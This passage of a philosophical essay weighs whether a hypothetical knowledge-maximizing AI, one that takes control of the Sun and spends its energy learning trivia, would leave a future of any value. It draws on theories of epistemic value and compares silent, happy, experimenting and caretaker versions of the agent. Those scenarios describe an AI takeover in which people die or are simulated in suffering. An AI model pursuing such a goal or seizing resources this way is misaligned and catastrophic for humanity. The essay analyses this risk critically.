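If all facts have equal value, however small, enough of them will outweigh any finite good. Suppose a billion facts would just make up for one of Wrenn's headaches. One second of the Sun's output would then make up for 10²⁶ headaches, or more than 10¹⁶ for every person alive. Someone who thinks all truths have a small and equal value must either welcome the agent's future or stop adding up the values this way.

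If each fact is worth less than the one before, the problem disappears. Even when the total has no upper limit, as in the second row, 10³⁵ facts are worth only 81 times as much as one fact that nobody wanted. Wrenn mentions this but rejects it, because the intrinsic value of a belief should depend on the belief itself and not on how many others someone has. A defender could reply that a mind's overall grasp of the world has intrinsic value, and that each further fact about a random program improves that grasp less than the last.

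*Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* challenges a different step. It argues that deriving what people ought to believe from the value of true beliefs leads us to approve implausible trade-offs, as often happens in ethics when people derive what is right from what is good. Someone could similarly accept that every fact in the agent's store has a little value and still deny that anyone ought to produce as much of that value as possible. That would be a reason not to admire the agent's way of choosing, though its collection might still be worth something.

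### Sentences are a poor measure of truth

Nick Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, thinks the puzzle comes from counting truths by the sentence, which he compares to measuring whisky in swigs. It would be better to learn that Affan has a daughter and a son than only that he has a daughter. This doesn't suggest that inquiry aims at something besides truth, because the longer sentence contains more truth. A sentence about how stars form may also contain more truth than one about two grains of sand, even though each looks like a single truth.

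In a later paper, *Truth and Epistemic Value*, Treanor compares a tourist pamphlet about a ruined Scottish castle with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The pamphlet has 37 sentences. Someone could rewrite the encyclopaedia as one enormous sentence, but it would still contain far more truth than the pamphlet. He also doubts that we could break either text into basic truths and count them. He doesn't say what the right measure would be.

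Sosa's sand shows that counting truths can be misleading. A cubic foot of sand with grains a quarter of a millimetre across holds about two billion grains, which makes about 2 × 10¹⁸ pairs, each with a distance to report. But three coordinates per grain, or six billion numbers in all, are enough to work out every distance. The gap can be even larger with programs, since the billion answers about which 30-bit programs stop contain only about 30 bits of information. So for a reader with unlimited computing power, the agent's store might hold much less truth than its length suggests.

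The agent, however, counts bits rather than sentences, and the number of bits doesn't depend on how someone divides the facts into sentences. If bits are the right measure of truth, Treanor's defence backfires, because the positions of the isotopes in a lump of silicon take up far more bits than the constants of physics.

Measuring in bits also lets us answer a challenge from Treanor. He says that to show that inquiry aims at more than truth, one would need two truths of equal size, one of which is better to know. A million flips of the bent coin and ten of the covered switches each provide about ten bits, but the coin's bias still seems better to know.

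Treanor could reply that bits are the wrong measure, since the number of bits an agent gains depends on its prior. He would then need a measure by which laws contain a great deal of truth. He quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who compared general propositions in science to seeds that already contain the future plant, which would mean that a law contains all its consequences. But in the same sense, a random program's text contains everything the program will print, and that output may be very dull. Pritchard adds that a long string of pointless claims is still insignificant, so having more truth can't be all that matters.

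### Which questions are worth asking

Grimm suggests looking at subjects instead of single truths. He might read *Don Quixote* for its own sake, but that doesn't mean he values reading as such, since he has no wish to read the Sears catalogue. He values the novel because it is funny and moving. Similarly, people can want the truth about the tides for its own sake because of something about the tides.

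Philip Kitcher, whom Grimm quotes, thinks we seek answers to the questions that matter to us, some of which simply fascinate us. Grimm finds this too vague. He argues that intellectual curiosity begins with puzzlement and asks why things are this way rather than that way, which distinguishes it from an interest in gossip. Academics may love to hear which professor is moving to which university, but few would keep following the same kind of news from Alpha Centauri after the novelty wore off.

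Grimm's test rules out some trivia, such as a number in a sealed box that radioactive decay produced purely by chance, because nothing explains why it was that number and not another. But the test doesn't rule out random programs. One program may stop after 4,000 steps while another that differs in a single instruction runs forever, and there is a reason for the difference. Grimm quotes William Alston's remark that we can seek an explanation on any subject, and takes it to show why curiosity seems unlimited. By the same reasoning, the test seems to admit the number of dust motes on the desk, since there is presumably an explanation of why there are 53 and not 54. Grimm could say that a question counts only if it really puzzles someone, but he would then have to specify whose puzzlement matters.

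Kitcher argues that knowledge is worth having only if it matters to people. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he compares science to map-making. A map of a city's underground railway and a map of its rocks can both be accurate, and neither is an unfinished version of one perfect map. What belongs on a map depends on what people want it for. By this standard, the agent's store of facts is worthless except for the few that answer somebody's question.

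But the agent has questions too, so if significance depends on whoever is asking, the number in the next box is significant to the agent, and premise 6 describes only what people happen to like. If significance depends on human interests, premise 6 stands and gives people a good reason not to build the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent is making a mistake.

Pritchard hopes to avoid this by starting with the character of a good inquirer. He says that someone who really loves truth prefers weighty truths to trivial ones because of that love, so valuing truth doesn't mean collecting as many true statements as possible. That is a fair description of good scientists. But to apply it to random programs, we need to know what makes a truth weighty, apart from the fact that good inquirers prefer it.

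How someone acquires a truth may also matter. Sosa (2021), in *On veritism. Pritchard's veritism*, imagines Big Brother brainwashing people into believing everything in an encyclopaedia. He argues that this would not be wholly good even if every entry were true and we cared only about knowledge. An agent that waits for a box to open isn't brainwashed, but it does little to earn its answer. An agent that searches for a short seed does some work, though only by trying one number after another.

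### Generality and explanation

Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) offers a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Hurka thinks knowledge is more valuable when it covers more things and when it explains more of a person's other beliefs. He pictures a well-ordered mind as a hierarchy, with general principles at the top and particular facts below. The law of gravity ranks high, while the position of one grain of sand ranks low because it explains almost nothing.

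A list of what random programs print would have very little hierarchy, so on Hurka's view it would be worth very little for its size. But the agent might also learn things with more structure. If it studied one large Game of Life grid for long enough, it could discover gliders, then rules for what happens when gliders collide, then larger machines built from those collisions. A theory of those machines would explain millions of lower-level details.

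Hurka's standard gives such a theory real value, although the rules of the game are arbitrary. That isn't absurd, since the rules of chess are arbitrary too and many people admire a deep understanding of chess. Premise 6 is therefore much more convincing for catalogues and sealed boxes than for a deep study of one artificial world.

However, ranking knowledge by generality doesn't prevent the small values of isolated facts from adding up. If a law of physics were worth a trillion isolated facts, an agent that learned 10³⁵ facts a second would match its value almost instantly. To keep physics from being outweighed, Hurka's standard would also need a limit on the total value of isolated facts.

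### An arbitrary program and a prized theorem

Pure mathematics is a hard case for anyone who thinks facts about programs are worthless, since mathematicians spend years on theorems with no known use. Fermat's Last Theorem is a good example. It states that if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

It would be easy to write a short program that tries every combination of numbers in turn and stops if it finds a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is true if and only if this program never stops, so when Andrew Wiles completed his proof in 1994, he also proved that the program runs forever. The theorem has the same logical form as many of the facts in the agent's store.

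The two facts differ in what they connect to. Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by showing that many elliptic curves correspond to modular forms, highly symmetrical functions from another part of mathematics. Other mathematicians have used that connection and his methods to prove much more. If a random program stops after 4,000 steps, there may be no better explanation than the steps themselves, and knowing that it stops may not help with anything else.

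But this is a difference of degree, and knowledge about arbitrary programs is sometimes valuable. In 2024 an online group called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled a question about Turing machines, very simple computers that follow a small table of rules. They proved that a machine with five states and two symbols, starting on a blank tape, can take at most 47,176,870 steps if it ever stops. The proof required them to analyze many millions of arbitrary small machines.

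Hardly anyone cares about most of those machines individually. People cared about the record, the methods that handled millions of machines at once, and a few machines that needed their own proofs. An agent that did the same on a vast scale would probably fill most of its memory with answers nobody would ever want to look up. But some of its answers might be discoveries that any remaining mathematicians would be delighted to have.

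### Knowledge as part of something larger

W. D. Ross thought knowledge was good in itself. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he asks the reader to imagine two universes with equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, where the people in one understand the laws of nature far better. He thinks that universe is clearly better. He also thinks it is better to know an isolated fact, such as the number of storeys in a building, than to be wrong about it, though he concedes that such facts may seem worthless and values knowing them less than understanding general principles. By that standard, the agent's store of trivia has some value.

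Ross also thought that no amount of pleasure could equal any amount of virtue. If understanding were superior to isolated facts in the same way, no amount of trivia could outweigh physics. But this is harder to believe about two kinds of knowledge than about virtue and pleasure, because isolated facts can gradually become understanding. There is no obvious point at which a list of facts about gliders becomes a theory, so it would be strange if the slightest understanding were worth more than 10³⁵ isolated facts.

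In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore instead argued that knowledge has little or no value by itself but is an essential part of the greatest goods, which he took to be affection between people and the enjoyment of beauty. For instance, loving a friend who really exists is much better than having the same feelings about someone imaginary. This is possible under Moore's principle of organic unities, according to which the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts.

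The principle also applies to whether trivial facts add up to something valuable. A fact about a random program may have a tiny amount of value or none, and a billion such facts together may still be worth hardly anything. More facts would not help, because nobody loves or enjoys anything the facts are about. An agent might be able to enjoy its discoveries, but only if it has experiences.

Moore's view gives less value to knowledge of physics than Ross's does. Ross could say that a universe in which the agent understood the laws of nature would be better than one in which it only catalogued programs. Moore would think the two about equally good if the agent took no pleasure in what it understood and had nobody to share it with.

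## What such a future would keep of what people value

Moore would ask who is left to enjoy what the agent knows, and most accounts of a good future also look beyond the knowledge itself. Suppose the prediction comes true, and a knowledge-maximizing agent controls the Sun and many other stars and spends most of their energy on learnable trivia. How bad this is depends on what else the future contains. Four versions cover most of the possibilities:

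- The silent agent has no experiences, and no people remain.
- The happy agent enjoys each discovery, and no people remain.
- The experimenter keeps people only as data, in records or in simulations.
- The caretaker gives human concerns a small weight next to its wish to learn, so some people may go on living.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a future good. Some count only pleasure and suffering. Others ask whether beings get what they want. Others think goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty are worth having whether or not anyone wants them. Some count only harm to people who already exist and see no value in creating new happy beings.

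The last column of the table describes what happens to people alive today. The other columns compare each future with a universe that stays empty after people have gone.

| Version | Pleasure and suffering | Satisfied desires | List of goods | Harm to people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent agent | Neutral | Neutral, unless a goal without feelings counts as a desire | Little or nothing | Everyone dies |
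| Happy agent | Good, depending on how much it feels | Good | Knowledge and pleasure, but no friendship | Everyone dies |
| Experimenter | Anywhere from good to far worse than empty | Often bad | Mixed | Everyone dies, and their copies may suffer |
| Caretaker | Good if people are happy | Good if people get what they want | Possibly the whole list, on a small scale | Perhaps none |

On the views in the last column, no amount of later joy could make up for the deaths. But those views give little reason to object to a patient agent that let everyone now alive live out a long and pleasant life and only prevented births, like Alexander's AI that forbids people to have children. It would harm those who wanted children or hoped that humanity would continue, but on these views the billion years of puzzles afterwards would not be a further objection.

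### Whether anyone is there to know

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky describes a mind much like the silent agent. It has every part of human values except the value of subjective experience, so it makes genuine discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them. He thinks a universe that nobody experiences might as well not exist, though he isn't sure that such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

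An AI doesn't need feelings to pursue learning. If Anyone Builds It points out that the chess program Stockfish beats the best human players without being happy when it wins. Pain probably began as a reflex that jerked a limb away from damage, and evolution later added the rest of our emotions. An AI can correct its beliefs when a plan fails without minding the failure. If it did want to feel good, it would have no obvious reason to make the feeling depend on discovery, since it could make itself feel good all the time.

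Whether the silent agent knows anything depends on what knowing is. If knowing only means storing truths and using them to predict and act, the agent knows a great deal. But Sosa thought that the value of a truth lies in someone's grasp of it, and a grasp that nobody experiences may not be worth much. Ross's two universes both contained people, who understood the laws of nature better in one than in the other. If one universe instead contained only a machine that stores the laws of nature, and the other only a machine that stores random digits, it would be much harder to feel that the first was better.

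Soares (2023), in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, compares an empty art gallery with one that has someone in it to appreciate the art. He would be delighted if people created AIs that could be that someone.

If the agent can enjoy its discoveries, the future might contain a great deal of pleasure, but the amount depends on how much the agent feels rather than how much it learns. An agent with a single stream of experience, about as intense as a person's, would take a billion years to have as much experience as the 8 billion people alive today have between them in less than seven weeks. To exceed humanity by this measure, the agent would have to feel far more intensely than people do or consist of a great many minds.

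Someone who built the agent hoping it would be happy might never find out whether it was. The silent agent and the happy agent have the same goal and open the same boxes, so people may not be able to tell them apart by their behaviour.

### New bits and new lessons

The happy agent never does exactly the same thing twice, because a perfect repetition would teach it nothing. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues that people need more than this to avoid boredom. Playing the same level of a video game forever would be boring even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time. A new seed in a sealed box is a similarly superficial change, even though it gives the agent 256 new bits to learn.

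Yudkowsky thinks we can't avoid repeating small things, such as breaths, and shouldn't want to get bored with very general ones, such as changing our beliefs in response to evidence. He wants novelty at the levels in between. He exempts the general activities because they leave an immense range of possibilities open. Even if learning counts as one of these activities, an agent that has settled on sealed boxes hardly uses that range. It resembles the aliens he imagines, who need only a new shade of pixel to keep from getting bored and would seem to us to be doing one thing over and over.

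One reader of the essay suspected that this was Yudkowsky's idea of boredom rather than humanity's, since plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year. Another gave bowling as an example. They have a point, but people who bowl every week also do other things, and many go for the company.

*Complex Novelty* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who is closer to the happy agent. Peer lives as software and has arranged for a program called his exoself to give him a new passion at random intervals. He has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he proved new results in group theory, wrote more than 300 comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain, finding each just as absorbing.

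Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying because another table leg teaches Peer nothing that the earlier ones didn't. Yet Peer's life is excellent if only pleasure counts, or if satisfied desires count, since he wants table legs and gets them. To explain what is wrong with his life, we need either a list of goods that carving lacks or a reason to discount desires that a program has installed. We need the same to explain what is wrong with the happy agent's life. Peer is better off than the agent in one way, since his exoself may choose opera again, while the agent will keep opening boxes as long as they are the easiest source of new information.

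Yudkowsky counts something as new if it teaches the learner an insight they didn't already have. Someone solving their first Rubik's Cube can learn general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone, but they learn much less from the second cube. He considers the possibility that deep insights will run out and leave people with facts such as 845 × 109 = 92,105 to learn.

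He hopes they won't, partly because he suspects, from the rapid growth of the Busy Beaver function, that ever larger programs keep showing new kinds of behaviour that no summary of the earlier ones could capture. He calls this suggestive rather than conclusive. The idea also complicates the case against the agent, because critics expect the agent to collect trivia such as facts about arbitrary programs. By his standard, it might find real novelty forever by studying the record-breaking programs, though it would find almost none by opening boxes.

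Yudkowsky anticipates that someone might not want to spend eternity on slightly larger programs, and replies that novelty is only one of the things a good life needs. One of his readers couldn't see how solving the nth irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than making the nth table leg.

### When people run out of interesting things

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks how people could find meaning in a world where technology had solved their practical problems. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) calls this a "post-instrumental" society, which goes beyond the end of work and scarcity. According to Arena's *A Solved World*, one source of meaning Bostrom considers is adding to the interestingness of the universe.

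Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a review of Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, reports that the book spends many pages on whether long lives and enormous populations would use up the opportunities to be interesting. Bostrom expects objective interestingness to peak around the arrival of machine superintelligence and perhaps stay very high for a decade or so. It would then fall below its level in even the stagnant periods of history, because people or machines might already have made the most important discoveries. If he is right, any civilisation that lasts long enough, and not only an AI with a badly chosen goal, will have trouble finding important things to learn.

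Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* says Bostrom suggests that when people run out of art, they could slightly adjust what they find interesting and learn to appreciate finer differences. Yudkowsky's aliens do almost the same with their pixels, and he considers them boring. *Against Against Boredom* goes further than Bostrom and argues that people might reasonably edit boredom out of themselves once further growth had slowed to tiny steps.

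Some thoughtful people would accept a future of fine distinctions for themselves, but they are imagining one in which people have made the important discoveries and still have one another. An agent that wants only bits may take up trivia before the important questions are answered, if trivia uses fewer resources.

### Whether one missing value spoils the rest

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* argues that human values have several parts, and that a future missing only one of them could lose nearly all its worth. Without boredom, a mind that otherwise shared our values might replay its single best experience forever. If it wanted the right feelings but didn't care whether they were true, it might feel that it had found the perfect lover and helped a friend when it had done neither. Yudkowsky claims that more than one such loss could be this serious, not that every one would be.

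He gives no formula, but part of the disagreement is about whether to add or multiply. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on each of consciousness, enjoyment, knowledge, novelty and care for others. The happy agent's future might get 1 each for consciousness, enjoyment and knowledge, and 0 for novelty and care for others. Its total would be 3 out of a possible 5 if we add the scores, but 0 if we multiply them.

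Multiplying the scores for everything people value is too strict, because a single 0 makes the total 0. A hermit who spends a lifetime happily studying mosses may score 0 for care for others, but hardly anyone would call such a life worthless. *If Anyone Builds It* says that losing humanity's sense of humour would be tragic, but a loss can be tragic without making everything else worthless. Consciousness is the strongest candidate for something whose absence would cancel the other values, because without it nobody can enjoy or suffer anything, and it is doubtful that anyone could be a friend.

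Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities that matter most, and says that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value. The happy agent has only consciousness, and the silent agent has none of the three. Someone who counts only pleasure would disagree with Yudkowsky about the happy agent, since a mind that enjoys the same thing forever still enjoys it.

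### When simulated people make things worse

A stored record of a person feels nothing. If the experimenter keeps only records, its future is therefore about as good or bad as the silent agent's, except that someone might later use the records to bring people back. But if it runs simulations detailed enough for the people in them to be conscious, those people have lives that can go well or badly.

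An agent that runs simulations for information has no reason to make the simulated lives pleasant. *God mode is boring* distinguishes how happy a world is from how interesting it is by comparing two imaginary worlds with trillions of people. In one, which the philosopher Derek Parfit described, everyone has a life barely worth living. The other resembles *Game of Thrones* on the scale of a galaxy, with great art, love and political intrigue, but also slavery and misery. Average happiness is about the same in both, but the second is far more interesting. An agent that wanted to learn about complex behaviour might well run the second world, or a much crueller version of it.

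The number of simulated people could be very large. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If a simulated person needed as much, a billionth of the Sun's output could run about 19 million billion people, more than two million times today's population. If one in a million of them were in agony, that would be 19 billion people.

A universe with that much suffering could be worse than an empty one, whether we judge it by pleasure and suffering or by frustrated desires. But the agent wouldn't aim at misery, and some of the people it simulates might be happy, so the good lives could outweigh the bad. Many people think, however, that extreme suffering matters more than an equal amount of pleasure. Judged by a list of goods such as friendship and art, the result would also be mixed, because simulated people could make friends and write poems but would also be experimented on.

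Consciousness can therefore only improve the happy agent's future, but it could make the experimenter's future the worst of the four. If the experimenter's simulations are not conscious, they only waste some energy.

The experimenter might lose interest in people, which in this case would be good because the experiments would end. It would also have no reason to run an identical simulation twice, and might prefer crude simulations that felt nothing. But a short period of experiments on this scale could contain more suffering than all of human history.

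### A small weight for people

The caretaker might seem to solve most of these problems. In the discussion below Soares's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that people care at least a little about what weaker creatures want, and that an AI might too. Even very slight concern might lead it to leave people a trillionth of the universe's resources. He still thought that an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions.

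A trillionth of the Sun's output alone is about 380 trillion watts, roughly 20 times as much energy as people use now. Leaving the Earth its natural sunlight would take about 450 times more, but that is still only half a billionth of the Sun's output.

However, a small weight in the agent's goal doesn't guarantee people a small share of the resources. Suppose the goal adds the two concerns together:

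score = bits learned + weight × human welfare

By the earlier estimate, the agent could use the Sun to learn about 10³⁵ bits per second. The Earth's share of sunlight, about half a billionth, would yield about 4.5 × 10²⁵ bits per second. The agent would leave the Earth its sunlight only if one second of life for everyone added at least that much to its score. If the score gave people's lives less weight, they might get nothing. Designers could avoid this by reserving a fixed share for people, if they could give the agent such a goal.

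The AI would also have to give weight to the right thing. Soares said that he might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but would rather spend it in a way that eventually led them to learn the meaning of friendship. The fish might not want that change. Similarly, a caretaker that loved learning might improve people by making them enjoy its boxes, as Peer enjoys his table legs. Those people would be happy and get what they wanted, so little would be wrong with the result on either the pleasure account or the desire account.

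Christiano thought that ordinary kindness avoids this mistake. Most people try something else when they find that others hate their help, and they often respect others by leaving them alone. That is plausible for people, but an AI could care in a different way. One reader of the post liked chickens and wished them well but would not mind a future without any, and an AI might be fond of humans in much the same way.

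Another reader asked why an AI with a trace of kindness couldn't also have a trace of something worse, such as enjoyment of its power over others or of its enemies' suffering. The reader thought death might be preferable to what such an AI would do with humanity. Christiano accepted that an AI could care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. A caretaker that cares slightly about people, but in the wrong way, could therefore be worse for those now alive than the silent agent.

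### Whether it could be a worthy successor

Some people would welcome a non-human future, even one very different from ours. Christiano sketched a view of this kind while discussing the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Rich Sutton. It holds that our ancestors' values gave way to ours and we benefited, and that if we were the newcomers, we wouldn't want an older species to keep us as slaves so that its own values would prevail. It also holds that the sterile futures critics describe are unrealistic, because real AIs would probably want something richer than paperclips.

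An inquiring mind is a particularly attractive successor to humanity. A large community of conscious AIs might argue with one another, find out why the universe has the laws it does, and enjoy the search. Such a future would contain pleasure, satisfied desires, knowledge and perhaps friendship. Calling it worthless because its members were not human would be prejudice. If the community came about without anyone killing or replacing people against their will, even those who count only harm to existing people would have little to object to.

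Soares agrees with much of this. He would consider the future a success if it were full of strange minds having their own kind of fun, even if he could barely understand it. *Cosmopolitan value* likewise welcomes a weird galactic civilisation of non-organic beings, and explains the dispute over paperclip maximizers as a disagreement about what they would do, not about how widely people should care. Soares argues that this generosity is itself a human value, and that an AI won't automatically have it, any more than an ant queen would automatically return our goodwill.

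The welcoming view depends on what the successor would be like. A community of inquirers would need to care about understanding, variety and one another, and a goal measured only in bits does not require any of these. Supporters can reasonably deny that only a human future could be good, but their best example is a different kind of agent from the one the six premises describe.

Defenders of such a future could argue that critics ask for too much. A commenter on *Complex value systems are required to realize* says that he tries to have only instrumental boredom, and calls it baseless to claim that creatures like him would create a worthless future. He may be right about himself. But someone whose boredom is instrumental can still want many different things and so may lead a varied life, whereas the knowledge-maximizing agent has only one goal.

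### The comparison with paperclips

In the standard example of a worthless future, an AI turns everything into paperclips. Such an AI would begin by doing a lot of real science. According to *In Praise of Boredom*, it would then settle on the best method it had found for making paperclips. A knowledge-maximizing agent would follow a similar course if it did physics to get faster computers and then turned to sealed boxes.

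For most of the accounts in the table, the difference between the two goals hardly matters. People now alive die in both futures. If both AIs are unconscious, neither future contains any pleasure. If both are conscious and equally satisfied, a paperclip brings as much pleasure as a revealed seed, and both AIs get what they want.

The knowledge-maximizing agent's future is clearly better than the paperclip maximizer's only if knowledge itself counts as a good. The paperclip maximizer would study physics only while that helped it make paperclips. The knowledge-maximizing agent would also learn things with no practical use, such as how life on Earth began or how extinct languages worked, as long as getting those bits took few enough resources. It might therefore keep a much fuller record of the universe and of humanity. If only conscious beings can have valuable knowledge, this would count only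 if the agent were conscious or somebody else eventually read the record.

The same interest in knowledge could lead to more suffering. A paperclip maximizer would have reason to simulate people only while they could still get in its way. A knowledge-maximizing agent might keep simulating them for as long as it could learn anything from them, and the simulated people might suffer. For someone who cares above all about preventing suffering, the paperclip maximizer's future could be the better one.
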